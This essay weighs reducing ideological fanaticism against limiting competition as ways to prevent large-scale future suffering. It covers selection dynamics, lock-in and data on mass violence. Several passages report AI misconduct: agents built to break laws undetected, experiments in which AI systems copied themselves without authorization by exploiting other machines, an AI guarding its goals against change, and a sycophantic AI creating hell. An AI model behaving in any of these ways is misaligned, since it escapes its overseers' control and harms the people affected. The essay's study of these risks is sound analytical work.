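# Reducing Fanaticism or Limiting Competition to Prevent Large-Scale Future Suffering

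## Selection, inheritance and the sources of future suffering

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a far greater scale than any so far. Some people who care about the long-term future think preventing such suffering should come before most other charitable aims. They have limited money and time, so they have to choose what to work on. One option is to make today's political culture less fanatical, for example by funding programmes that reduce hostility between political camps. Another is to limit competition between states, firms and AI systems, for example by working on treaties that would keep rival states from racing to deploy dangerous technology.

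Reducing fanaticism and limiting competition might both do some good. Which does more depends partly on where the values of the distant future come from. They might come from today's culture, through teaching, institutions and deliberate design. Or competition might select among them, so that after enough time the dominant values are the ones that helped their holders win, largely regardless of what people believed in the 2020s.

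How many people already work on each problem also matters. Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, notes that many people try to reduce political polarization simply because they want better government, so that work is less neglected than the small size of the s-risk field would suggest. The same is presumably true of limiting competition, because many people work on arms control, so neglect alone is probably not enough to decide between the two.

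### How suffering on that scale could arise

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) reserves the term "s-risk" for suffering several orders of magnitude beyond the current total. Even the slaughter of about 70 billion land animals for meat in 2020, a count DiGiovanni cites, does not qualify. Baumann sorts the ways suffering on this scale could arise into three groups.

*Incidental* suffering is a side effect of pursuing something else. Factory farming is a familiar, relatively small-scale example. Farms keep animals in miserable conditions because that is the cheapest way to meet the demand for meat, and nobody needs to want the animals to suffer. A future version might involve artificial minds. Animals evolved to learn from pain, so artificial learning systems might also learn faster with negative reward signals. If sufficiently advanced learners can suffer (a contested assumption), an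 economy that ran enormous numbers of them would cause suffering as a by-product.

*Agential* suffering is suffering that someone inflicts on purpose. Motives include sadism and retributivism, the view that the suffering of wrongdoers is good in itself. An example would be a regime that used advanced technology to torment its enemies without end. *Natural* suffering involves no powerful agent, as when wild animals starve or die of disease. It would become an s-risk if such lives were common on many planets. Baumann worries least about natural s-risks because there is no sign of alien life, and he would count the suffering of wild animals that humans carried to other planets as incidental. The choice between moderating culture and limiting competition therefore depends mostly on agential and incidental suffering.

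Competition can produce deliberate cruelty as well as indifference, so attributing deliberate harm to fanatics and side effects to competition is only roughly right. Baumann describes how an escalating war tends to reinforce sadism, tribalism and retributivism, and how one side might threaten to bring about a worst-case outcome to make the other yield. All of this is fairly speculative, and Baumann calls his scenarios informed guesses that might cover only a small fraction of the real risk.

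### What counts as fanaticism

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* links fanatical ideologies to most deaths from mass violence since 1800. It defines ideological fanaticism as a combination of three traits: absolute certainty about both facts and morals, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them", and a readiness to use any means, including brutal violence. The Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled Cambodia in the late 1970s, expressed this certainty in a slogan about its leadership, which it called Angkar: "Angkar is an organization that cannot make mistakes."

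The essay treats all three traits as necessary because each one alone is much less dangerous. Its hypothetical "Bayesian Nazi" shares the hatred but holds his beliefs as probabilities, so he might still change his mind. Someone who is certain and ready for violence but hates nobody has no motive for mass harm, and someone with hateful beliefs who rejects violence doesn't act on them.

The definition also separates fanaticism from strong moral conviction. Martin Luther King Jr. held views that were radical for his time, but he stayed open to evidence, built coalitions across racial lines and opposed violence. A programme against fanaticism therefore targets the refusal to reconsider, hatred and the belief that any means are justified, and need not make people care less about justice.

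Polarization is harder to classify because affective polarization, the dislike and distrust of supporters of the opposing political party or camp, overlaps with the "us and them" trait without amounting to fanaticism. A voter can loathe the other party's supporters and still accept losing an election to them. The essay treats fanaticism as a continuum with several dimensions and places hyper-partisan activists in a vast middle ground, alongside religious traditionalists and conspiracy theorists. It recommends reducing polarization but rates interventions on AI as higher-leverage. Whether the recommendation to reduce polarization makes sense depends on whether ordinary partisan dislike contributes to the extreme end of the continuum, which is an empirical question.

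### Selection and inheritance

Competitive selection is the process by which actors, practices or values that are better at gaining and holding resources become more common, whether or not anyone wants this. The biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions for it, which *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates in general terms, without reference to genes: individuals differ (variation), they pass on their characteristics (heritability), and the variants spread at different rates (differential success, or fitness).

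*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives an example of the conditions for natural selection at work outside biology. Companies deploy AI agents with varying constraints. Most tell their agents not to break the law, but a few less responsible companies tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. The less constrained agents have more options, so they do better on the rare occasions when an undetected crime is profitable. Other companies then copy the more successful design. After enough rounds, the looser constraint becomes normal, even if almost every manager involved would have preferred all agents to obey the law.

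Even a small advantage can make a trait nearly universal, given enough time. Suppose 1% of a population carries a trait that multiplies the ratio of carriers to non-carriers by 1.02 each generation. The trait would reach 99% of the population in about 460 generations. That would take more than 11,000 years with human generations of 25 years, but about fifteen months if a generation lasted one day. Hendrycks likewise argues that the number of generations matters more than their length in years.

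States and institutions fit the three conditions less neatly than companies' software does, since a state doesn't have offspring in the ordinary sense. This may not matter much. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that a population can evolve by selection even when its members never reproduce, so long as interactions with the environment change the mix of variants over time. The paper is about the origins of life, but the analogous process in politics would be that the mix of states shifts as some kinds collapse and others endure. States also copy one another's armies, tax systems and laws, which is a looser kind of heredity.

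Cultural inheritance is the passing on of values by teaching, imitation, institutions or deliberate design. Selection also needs heredity, so the two are not strict opposites. When selection is strong, values are passed on according to their effect on power and resources, but when it is weak, almost anything can decide which values are passed on, such as a founder's convictions, a popular book or habit. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, thinks selection is mostly weak at present. He calls the present an "age of spandrels", after the biological term for by-products that evolution did not select for, because most art, science and social norms do little to help their carriers outlast other people. He allows for exceptions. Catholicism encourages large families by prohibiting birth control, which gave it better demographic prospects than the Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade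 procreation.

Tomasik also notes that values change a good deal even without much selection. This is a problem for anyone hoping to improve the far future through culture, because a value may drift over time even when selection is weak.

### Farming and constitutions

The main historical case for the power of selection is the rise of agriculture, as described in Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2023). Farming produced more food per unit of land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support larger populations. When growing populations led farmers and foragers to fight over land, the farmers tended to win. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves, and after thousands of years nearly everyone in the world was a farmer. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. Their health affected the outcome only through their ability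 to take and hold land, and their larger numbers evidently mattered more.

The writer Jared Diamond called the change "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi's answer is that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it. Stone Age people had no means of coordinating across the world to keep foraging, even if most of them would have liked to. (Assadi is careful to call this competitive account a plausible interpretation of the evidence, and no more than that.)

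He gives counterexamples to show that choices can shape history for centuries. Some political constitutions and many features of the world religions have lasted a long time, although they are not obviously the most competitive arrangements available. Many countries also restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer and looser rules might make them richer.

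The religions are an ambiguous example, since those that lasted may have survived partly because their doctrines about family size or conversion helped them spread. The time spans also differ, as constitutions have lasted centuries while the displacement of foragers took millennia. Assadi himself suspects that the modern freedom to ignore competition is temporary, for two reasons. Wealth per person is far above subsistence, which leaves room for values that are a competitive disadvantage, but growth must stop if there is a limit to what people can extract from fixed resources, and population could then catch up. Technology also changes too fast for any practice to stay advantageous long enough to take over, but selection will have time to work if technology ever settles down.

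### Lock-in, and what AI changes

Changes made today matter for the far future only if something makes their effects last. Value lock-in is a state in which the values that govern a civilization can no longer change, or hardly can. DiGiovanni uses the broader notion of a *persistent state*, which the world, once in it, does not leave for a very long time. Nobody can trace the effects of a grant over a million years, but someone might be able to tell that one persistent state is more prone to s-risks than another, and that a certain policy makes the worse one less likely. They would then only have to forecast events up to the point when the world enters such a state, although DiGiovanni grants that even this may be very hard.

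Lock-in could result from a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with one highest decision-making authority that can prevent threats to its supremacy. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI system. Tomasik reports that Bostrom thinks life from Earth will more likely than not eventually form one. A singleton would end the contest between rival powers, but whether the result was good or terrible would depend on who ran it.

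Assadi's term *evolutionary future* means a future that competition drives in a direction almost no one would have chosen, whether or not that direction is bad. The definition excludes competition that someone sets up for a purpose, such as a regulated market, and compromises that the dominant actors would have accepted beforehand. Assadi argues that avoiding an evolutionary future requires a world government, strong coordination among many actors, or a strong advantage for defence over attack.

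An evolutionary future can end in a kind of lock-in too. If technology stagnates, the practices that win at that level of technology may stay dominant indefinitely. Competition can also change what the actors want, and Assadi notes that this weakens the hope of stopping competition later. Even if people or their successors one day formed a world government and chose deliberately, they might do so with values that centuries of competition had altered.

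Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, could strengthen inheritance or selection. Assadi lists several ways AI systems could strengthen inheritance by preserving values better than books and successors do. Digital error correction could keep complicated information intact. The systems need not age or die, and if their goals drifted, someone could restore an earlier copy. DiGiovanni adds that a capable AI might protect its goals because it judges any proposed change to itself by the goals it has now, and a change of goals usually looks bad by that standard. The first AI that could defeat its rivals and fix its goals in place might start a persistent state.

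Software is easy to copy and modify, and selection depends on both. Hendrycks describes a hypothetical in which AI systems rewrite their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour, so that millions or billions of generations pass within a human lifetime. At present, people still do much of the selecting. According to *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), humans will probably keep control of AI reproduction at least at first, because they decide which systems get computing resources.

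Researchers disagree about how long that will last. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) defends its authors' earlier warning about "evolvable AI" against the philosopher Maarten Boudry. He agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a grave threat but thinks they overstate how near it is. They cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting, or copied themselves without authorization by exploiting weaknesses in other machines. They concede that this is not yet a result of evolution, and much of their case is precautionary. The experiments show that AI systems can copy themselves, but not that inherited differences within a population of them decide which ones spread outside human control.

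Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, single out a useful distinction in the original warning between "breeder" settings, where humans control the process, and open "ecosystem" settings. But competition may limit what humans can choose even when they control how AI reproduces. A company that keeps whichever agent earns the most is applying a criterion set by its market. If it keeps a gentler but less profitable agent instead, it may lose ground to a company that doesn't.

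Together, these accounts suggest two simple inferences, both of which need testing. If inheritance dominates, today's culture matters most, especially if lock-in comes soon, because the values people hold at lock-in, including fanatical ones, will persist. If selection dominates, a more moderate culture lasts only as long as people don't lose too much power by being moderate. The rules of competition then matter more, because they determine which conduct is rewarded.

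## The case for moderating political culture first

If the people who hold power at lock-in keep their values for good, it matters a great deal whether any of them are fanatics. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by David Althaus and his co-authors, makes the fullest case for this concern. It focuses on terminal values, the things people want for their own sake. Better technology gives powerful people more control over what happens, so outcomes increasingly depend on what those people ultimately want. Some fanatics want their enemies to suffer. They might still want this after very long reflection, in which case an AI that faithfully carried out their wishes would make things worse.

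### From accidents to intentions

Most deaths today are unintended. Old age, disease, accidents and hunger kill far more people than murder and war do. But deaths from infectious disease and starvation have fallen dramatically since 1800, largely thanks to technology. Extrapolating from this trend, the authors argue that a civilization with near-complete control over its surroundings could eliminate most unintended harm, leaving mostly harm that somebody wants. Althaus adds that in a world of abundance people would have little reason to argue about how to create jobs, so more of their disagreements would be about ultimate values.

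The difference between being indifferent to suffering and wanting it is therefore very important. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, an earlier and shorter statement of the case, prompted an exchange about this difference. Suppose a selfish person profits from a method of training AI systems that makes them suffer. Altruists could offer that person resources to use a slightly less efficient method. A deal would be much harder to reach with someone who thought the suffering was good. Bargaining might therefore remove a lot of incidental suffering but little agential suffering.

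A commenter on that post doubted that technology would help so reliably. Factory farming was a technological advance too, and it made meat cheaper while increasing the moral harm. Painful stimuli might also turn out to be the best way to make AI systems obedient. The author agreed that there is no strong reason to expect technology to improve people's morals, and acknowledged probably worrying more about incidental s-risks than the average person working on s-risks. Bargaining also requires altruists with something to offer, and strong selection may leave few of them.

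The longer essay also concedes in a footnote that evolutionary, economic and other structural forces will probably shape terminal values largely, though not completely. This matters a lot for the choice between moderating culture and limiting competition. Even if terminal values decide how the future goes, today's values may not, because competition could change them in the meantime.

### Wanting others to suffer

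Most people's intuitions about punishment are at least partly retributive, but they want to punish only a fairly small number of serious wrongdoers, and they don't want the punishment to be extreme or permanent. Fanaticism could remove both limits. A fanatic may think that everyone who disagrees deserves punishment, and that no punishment is too severe for people they see as irredeemably evil.

Nazi concentration camps, Stalin's Gulag and the Khmer Rouge's Tuol Sleng prison all used systematic torture. Some of it served to extract information or frighten others, but its intensity often seems to have gone beyond what those purposes required. Advanced AI might let a regime with similar motives torment its enemies on a far larger scale, possibly forever, while giving up little to do so.

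The authors worry most about a religious version, in which someone builds a hell. They know of no serious theologian who has proposed this, and they expect most believers to consider it blasphemous, since Christianity and Islam reserve that judgment for God. Their concern is people who misread their own religion. Some fanatics try to make prophecies come true. The jihadist group ISIS, for example, wasted resources on holding Dabiq, a town of no strategic value, because a prophecy placed a final battle there. An extremely sycophantic AI might even create a hell without instructions, because its user expected one to exist. Secular fanatics might do something similar to "traitors" or "counterrevolutionaries". All of this is speculative, but the argument doesn't require any particular scenario to be likely, only that people with such wishes hold enough power.

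Fanatics could cause suffering on an astronomical scale without taking over the world, even if they permanently controlled only 1% of the accessible universe. A strong defensive advantage would make this outcome more likely, because gentler neighbours couldn't intervene without unacceptable losses. Assadi lists such an advantage among the ways to avoid an evolutionary future, so something that protects people from competition could also protect a regime that tortures them.

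Such regimes are currently weak. By one count, fanatical ideologies clearly govern three authoritarian states (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan), which have about 2% of the world's population and 0.5% of its economic output. Individual fanatics are much more numerous, perhaps 500 million to 1 billion. That estimate is very rough because it uses support for ideological violence as a proxy and relies mostly on surveys that are 10 to 20 years old.

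### Would reflection help?

Some people hope that humanity could postpone irreversible decisions until it has thought carefully about what is worth doing, a proposal often called the *long reflection*. A related hope is that AI could act on what people would want if they were wiser. Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, coherent extrapolated volition, is what people would want if they knew more, had more time to think, and were closer to the people they wish they were.

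A zealot, however, may wish to be more zealous. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, fanatics' deepest desire often seems to be vindication, and when the facts conflict with their beliefs, they try to change the facts. Yigal Amir, who assassinated the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995, apparently did so partly to make predictions in the Torah come true. The paper also describes a hypothetical ageing theocrat who gains control of a superintelligent AI in 2040 after a career of torture and executions. To correct his beliefs, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities, and it isn't obvious that an AI acting in his interests would do that.

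Yudkowsky has suggested that terrorists would need a good deal of humility to build an aligned superintelligence, and might therefore choose to include everyone's values. The authors reply that fanatics could steal the technology. Past fanatical regimes built rockets and nuclear weapons without becoming wiser.

The claim that fanatics would endorse their values on reflection is probably the least well-supported step in the argument. Nobody has observed a fanatic undergo anything like idealized reflection. The paper infers the result from how fanatics behave now, when changing their minds can mean losing their friends, their purpose and sometimes their lives. It also says that many fanatics can reform, and that fanatical movements contain many conformists and opportunists, so the claim is more plausible for a committed core than for the average follower. The core may be what matters if its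 members end up controlling the AI. The paper also mentions a possible way around the problem, which is to tell fanatics that if they are right, further learning can only confirm it.

Giving an AI fixed principles instead of a particular person's wishes would avoid some of these difficulties, but someone has to choose the principles, and a fanatic might choose *Mein Kampf*. The authors conclude that the worst futures may come from AI that does exactly what its owner intends. Until now, doing harm on a huge scale has required control of a state, but a small group with sufficiently capable AI might not need one. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a similar point in a 2023 podcast interview, predicting that some people would want an AI to promote their religion rather than help them question it.

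### The record since 1800

The authors support their argument with a dataset of mass violence since 1800. It contains 116 events that each killed more than 100,000 people and together killed 266 million. They left out accidental famines and pandemics because they wanted evidence about what killers want. The ten worst events account for 181 million deaths, or 68%. They judge that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of these ten, meaning it was at least among the handful of most important causes. The two exceptions are the First World War, which they attribute primarily to geopolitical competition, and King Leopold II's rule over the Congo, which they attribute primarily to greed.

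They also classified the perpetrators in every event with more than 500,000 deaths. These events caused 253 million deaths in total. Fanatical actors were responsible for 174 million (69%) and non-fanatical actors for 40 million (16%), while about 39 million fall in neither group. Totalitarian regimes account for 60% of all deaths and democracies for less than 3%.

Almost 80% of the deaths from fanatical actors came from totalitarian regimes, so someone could read the figures as a warning about political systems rather than beliefs. The authors answer that the beliefs usually came first. Hitler, for example, published *Mein Kampf* in 1925, years before he had the power to build a totalitarian state.

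The authors, who stress that they aren't historians, made several judgment calls:

- They split the Second World War into three entries.
- They included the Holodomor, the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s, because evidence suggests that Stalin deliberately made it worse. They excluded the famine of Mao's Great Leap Forward (around 30 million deaths) and the famines in British India (25 to 30 million).
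- For the Taiping Rebellion, the Dungan Revolt and Leopold's Congo, they included deaths from disease and starvation. They estimate that direct violence caused only about half of the deaths in the Taiping Rebellion and the Dungan Revolt.
- They didn't adjust for the size of the world's population. Had they done so, the Napoleonic Wars would probably have entered the top ten and reduced the eight fanatical entries to seven.

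The famines don't change the headline figure much. Adding both to the 253 million lowers the fanatical share to about 56%, or to about 66% if the Great Leap Forward counts as fanatical. The method isn't circular, despite one reader's complaint, because people can also kill deliberately out of greed or strategic interest.

The evidence has two larger problems. First, the paper leaves out unintended deaths, so its data can't show whether agential harm has been worse than incidental harm. The paper defends this choice on the ground that intentions predict the far future better, but that claim depends on the terminal values argument and has no independent support from the data. Second, the paper says that power-seeking and competition were present in essentially all atrocities, so a similar table for competition might show ten out of ten. The record is good evidence that fanaticism makes mass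 killing worse, but it doesn't show that fanaticism matters more than the rivalries in which fanatics gain power and fight.

### A survey about hell

To find out whether many people would want eternal punishment, researchers surveyed 3,082 adults in the US, the UK, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and analysed the answers of 1,084. One item stated that if hell didn't exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". A response counted as "consistent and concerning" only if the respondent agreed with this statement, selected "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should experience unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of all people, or roughly 80 million, deserve such pain forever.

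In the US, the UK and Pakistan, 11–14% of respondents met all three conditions, compared with 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Two similar items asked whether there should be a system that makes deserving people suffer forever and whether respondents would create one themselves. The figures for these were somewhat lower, at 7–11% in the first three countries and 16–24% in the others.

The analysis excluded almost two thirds of the sample. To stay in, respondents had to pass two attention checks, say they had answered completely honestly, and give a valid age. To rule out contradictory answers, the share of people they thought deserved extremely happy lives and the share they thought deserved unbearable pain forever could add up to at most 110%, with the extra 10% allowing for bad arithmetic. A stricter filter, which left 748 people, gave similar but somewhat less punitive results.

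This filtering probably removed a lot of careless answers, but the need for so much of it is a bad sign. In Pakistan only 13% of respondents met the criteria. Even there, 51% agreed with creating hell, 25% also chose "Forever", and only 10.5% met the third condition as well. The samples came from online platforms and don't represent national populations. British and American respondents came from one platform, Prolific, and those in the other four countries came from another, Positly, so some of the apparent differences between countries may be differences between platforms.

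The questions were also very hypothetical. The paper suggests that people hurrying through the survey might have read the hell question as little more than a chance to express disapproval of evil people. Others may have thought of hell as a deterrent. Agreeing with a survey item takes little effort, whereas building a torture system would normally take years of work and the help of many others. The paper reasonably replies that if a powerful AI asked people what they wanted and then did it, acting on a preference could become about as easy as answering a survey.

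The survey makes it hard to argue that nobody would ever want this. It is much weaker evidence of the exact percentages, or of what people would do with real power. These attitudes were also only moderately linked to fanaticism. Wanting to create hell correlated at 0.26 to 0.37 with several items that measure fanaticism, and at 0.25 with sadism. A programme that greatly reduced fanaticism might therefore leave many people with extreme views on punishment.

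### Conquerors and liberals

In the online discussion of the essay, one commenter asked whether magically removing fanaticism would have stopped Genghis Khan. The Mongols tolerated other religions and, on this view, simply wanted an empire. The commenter added that European colonizers would have won with or without an ideology because they had better weapons than the people they conquered. The commenter concluded that atrocities come from imbalances of power and that the remedy is to spread power more evenly.

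One co-author replied that Genghis Khan may have had religious motives too. This isn't very convincing, given his empire's religious tolerance. A better reply was that pure conquerors have no reason to make anyone suffer forever and would in principle be open to compromise. The co-author also argued that rivals of similar strength are more likely to fight destructive wars, citing the relative peace between states during American dominance from about 1990 to 2015.

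This answers the objection for agential suffering but not incidental suffering. A conqueror who wanted only an empire could still use the labour of artificial minds that suffer, particularly if rivals were doing the same. The commenter also argued that a benevolent power may not stay benevolent because values can always drift, which Tomasik notes too.

Another critic, a sociologist from Indonesia, argued that ideologies can be dangerous when they look rational and moderate. Between 500,000 and 1 million people died in the Indonesian anti-communist massacres of 1965–66, which Western powers encouraged and helped with intelligence. Althaus accepted that the US bears substantial responsibility, but attributed the killings largely to fanatical anti-communism and said that liberal democracies had failed to live up to their own principles. Other commenters pointed out that communists say the same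 about Stalin. Althaus answered that American officials had to hide such operations from Congress and the public because they violated the system's rules, whereas Marxism-Leninism concentrates power in one party by design.

This reply has some merit, and the low death toll of democracies in the dataset fits it. But it also stretches the concept of fanaticism. If officials in a liberal democracy count as fanatics once they support a massacre, the label explains less and is harder to apply in advance. Althaus agreed that liberals shouldn't be complacent about their own capacity for error, and presumably people who worry about s-risks shouldn't be either. One reader warned that longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, could produce its own fanatics, because a vast enough future can seem to justify anything in the present.

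### What the authors would do first

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* rates AI-related measures as more neglected and plausibly higher-leverage than moderating political culture, and the authors expect to do most of their future work on those measures. They judge that no political or societal measure does exceptionally well on importance, tractability (how much progress extra work would bring) and neglectedness. They still think such measures could be worthwhile, because societies spend enormous sums on politics and even a small gain in cost-effectiveness could be valuable.

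They are most enthusiastic about four kinds of AI-related work. The first is preventing coups that rely on AI, for instance by training AI systems to refuse to help with them. The second is compute governance, here meaning keeping the chips needed for advanced AI away from fanatical regimes. They would also like developers to give AI systems a wise and compassionate character and to test them for fanatical traits. Finally, for a world with superintelligent AI, they want rules that fanatics can't exploit, above all a universal ban on deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being.

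The authors argue for reducing polarization because opposing extremes strengthen each other. In Germany, Communists and Nazis together won 13% of the vote in 1928 and 56% in 1933, while each side used the other's violence to justify its own. The authors think contemporary Western politics is far from that point. They favour proportional representation, since parties that may need coalition partners have less reason to demonize one another. Magnus Vinding, who also writes about s-risks, notes in *Reasoned Politics* (2022) that parliamentary systems appear to be less polarized, more peaceful and less prone to coups than the alternatives. The authors quote him but think it very unrealistic that the United States would adopt a parliamentary system.

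They also concede that swings in political opinion might cancel out over millennia. Today's politics matters for the far future mainly if transformative AI arrives soon, perhaps within a decade, and locks in the results. But a short deadline also makes cultural work harder, because electoral systems and political norms usually change slowly. The case for moderating culture is therefore strongest if lock-in comes soon enough for today's values to persist, but late enough to leave time to change them.

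The authors' list of political measures also includes international cooperation. By their own crude analysis, more than 70% of major revolutions between 1900 and 2010 happened during great-power conflicts or as a direct result of them, and revolutions are one of the main ways fanatics have come to power. Preventing such conflicts would therefore be a way to limit both competition and fanaticism. Yet the authors also support export controls on advanced chips and want liberal democracies to gain influence relative to their rivals. They acknowledge that export controls could raise tensions and encourage China to build up its own chip industry, but they accept that risk because they care so much about who ends up controlling the technology. Someone who thinks the race itself is the main danger would probably be less willing to accept it.

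## The case for limiting competition first

Althaus and his co-authors grant that competition and other structural forces will probably do much to shape what people ultimately want. The case for limiting competition first starts from there:

1. If competition between states, firms or AI systems continues, values that cost their holders resources lose ground to values that don't.
2. A gain in today's culture will therefore fade if it is costly to maintain, unless something shields it from competition.
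3. So the shield should come first, and work on culture can follow once it is in place.

Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, describes how competition erodes values. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, describes one kind of protection against this, and Assadi asks what else could provide it. None of them compares such protection with efforts to moderate political culture, so the third step of the argument is an inference from their work. The second step also has an exception, because a cultural gain that helps a country compete needs no protection. For example, a country whose parties can work together may be better governed and richer as a result.

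### How competition wears values away

A common worry about AI races is that developers who expect the winner to take everything have a strong incentive to cut corners on safety. Allan Dafoe, the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that intense competition also gives decision-makers a reason to sacrifice anything else people value when it conflicts with competitive performance. He calls this *value erosion*, and suggests that privacy, relative equality and markets without monopolies may already be eroding. In the long run, competition could spread kinds of countries, companies or autonomous AI systems that lock in bad values.

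Suppose a country forbids employers to monitor their workers with AI, and the ban reduces its output by 1%. Competition from a rival country without such a ban could be enough to put the ban under pressure, even if everyone in the first country likes privacy.

This can happen without anyone behaving especially badly. Dafoe compares it to the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg warfare, strategic bombing and climate change. It is hard to blame any one person or group for all these effects, or to find one whose better conduct would have prevented them. The argument about fanaticism, by contrast, is mostly about people who intend harm.

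In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe responded to the old saying that technology merely opens a door by arguing that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Many groups can ignore a new technology at first, but once one group gains an advantage from it, the others eventually have to adopt it or lose resources to that group. Assadi argues that farming spread in the same way.

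Bostrom sees no firm reason to suppose that evolutionary pressures will always push in desirable directions, a point he had made at greater length in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Tomasik says that in that paper's scenarios, unconstrained selection leads to outcomes unrelated or even opposed to moral value. Assadi adds two speculative examples. In one, digital minds evolve to become better at their jobs, and their goals gradually change. In the other, from the economist Robin Hanson, civilization spreads through space without coordination. Agents that spend resources on anything except copying themselves and claiming more space slowly lose out to agents that don't.

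An obvious objection is that most people alive today are richer, healthier and better educated than nearly everyone before them, despite centuries of fierce competition. Assadi accepts that these trends may well continue for some time, and notes that many predictions of imminent Malthusian disaster have been badly wrong. But industrial states may have treated their citizens better partly because they needed educated, willing workers and soldiers. If so, human welfare improved partly because it helped states compete, and it might stop improving if AI systems did most of the work and fighting.

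### Three ways to stop selection

Assadi lists three conditions: a world government, strong multilateral coordination and a strong defensive advantage. Each would stop selection in a different way.

A world government could use its monopoly on force to ban practices that people don't want but that bring a military or economic advantage. In the privacy example, the rival country would have to obey the same ban, so the ban would no longer put anyone at a disadvantage. The government could also require practices that have drawbacks now but good effects later.

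Bostrom's singleton is a broader idea. It must be able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. It could be a superintelligent AI that stays out of daily life and only enforces a few background conditions. It could also contain many independent agents with different goals. According to Bostrom, all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems. One of these is harmful evolution, which a singleton could redirect by changing which traits help their carriers spread.

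One of his examples blurs the line between limiting competition and changing culture. In it, a moral code tells its followers to give other followers preferential treatment. If enough people adopted the code and could check who complied, outsiders would have a selfish reason to join. Once the code was universal and detailed enough to coordinate the whole world, it would count as a singleton, so the change in culture would itself limit competition.

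A world government could prevent an evolutionary future, but it might not use its power to do so, or might not last. Assadi points out that even a million years of world government would cover only a tiny fraction of the time Earth will remain habitable. Bostrom thinks a singleton might last forever if surveillance and similar technologies let it suppress every internal challenge, although a permanent tyranny would be terrible.

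With strong multilateral coordination, actors agree to give up an advantageous practice. Assadi takes an example from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, agreed to limit the number of licences to prevent overfishing. They divided the water into numbered locations, drew lots for them, and moved over one place each day so that everyone got a turn at the good spots. The fishers monitored and enforced the system themselves.

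Rival states find this harder, even when everyone is perfectly rational, because they can't safely share all the relevant information. For example, the United States might struggle to prove that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack without revealing something that would help an enemy prevent the retaliation. States also can't easily commit to keeping agreements. Suppose two countries agree that the stronger one would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by agreeing that the stronger country gets 60% of the disputed resources. But those resources would make it even stronger, and nothing would stop it from making new demands.

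Technology might help with both problems. Reliable lie detectors could show how determined a leader really was. Countries could place large sums in escrow and forfeit them if they broke an agreement, or rivals could jointly build "treaty bots" that enforced it automatically. But joint engineering could go wrong. Assadi cites a 2015 programming contest that asked for innocent-looking code that would secretly cheat in an imaginary nuclear disarmament scheme. The winning program could make an object with very little fissile material pass as a warhead, which would let a country get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

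Almost perfect coordination between advanced AI systems would make an evolutionary future very unlikely, but Assadi isn't convinced it will happen. Some people expect it because the systems could show each other their code and modify themselves to keep promises. But if they resemble today's machine learning systems, their code may be hardly more transparent to them than human brains are to humans.

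A strong defensive advantage, by contrast, requires no agreement. A group that can easily hold its territory can ignore its competitors and live as it likes. Isolation gave foragers on some remote islands this kind of advantage, because farmers couldn't reach them for a long time. In one such place, the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, some islanders still live by foraging.

The expansion of the universe might eventually provide similar protection by cutting groups of galaxies off from one another, but this will take tens of billions of years, which leaves a great deal of time for selection to act first. According to the strategy-stealing argument, a group could compete as hard as everyone else until it was safe and then pursue its own values. But its members may be unwilling to do this because, as Assadi notes, they might have to give up consumption now for benefits in the very distant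 future.

### A lower bound on the probability

If an evolutionary future is certain whenever all three conditions are absent, it must be at least as likely as their joint absence. Assadi writes this as a product:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination | no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage | no world government and no strong coordination)

The vertical bar means "given that". Assadi doesn't argue for particular numbers, so these are invented. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that no world government will form. If none forms, they think there is a 70% chance that strong coordination will fail, and if both are missing, a 60% chance that there will be no strong defensive advantage. The lower bound is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336, or about 34%.

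This assumes that humanity doesn't go extinct or lose power to uncontrolled AI systems first. If there is a 10% chance that one of these happens, the bound falls to 0.336 × 0.9, or about 30%.

The probabilities need to be conditional because the conditions may fail for the same reasons. The mistrust that prevents a world government might also make treaties less likely. If this raises the 70% in the example to 90%, the product rises from 0.336 to 0.432.

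Assadi says that anyone very confident that humanity will choose its future must be very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold. That doesn't require near-certainty about any single condition. Someone who gives each condition a 70% chance, assuming the previous ones failed, gets a lower bound of only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, on the probability of an evolutionary future. The true probability could be much higher, since such a future might also arise in other ways, such as after a world government collapsed.

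The weak point is the assumption that an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions are absent. If it happens in only half of such cases, they contribute 0.168 to the probability instead of 0.336, and 0.336 is no longer a lower bound. There is some reason to doubt the assumption, because people today can still keep up many practices that put them at a competitive disadvantage, even though there is no world government and the world's coordination and defences fall well short of what Assadi has in mind. He suspects that this freedom is temporary, which is plausible but not certain.

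### If competition overrides choice

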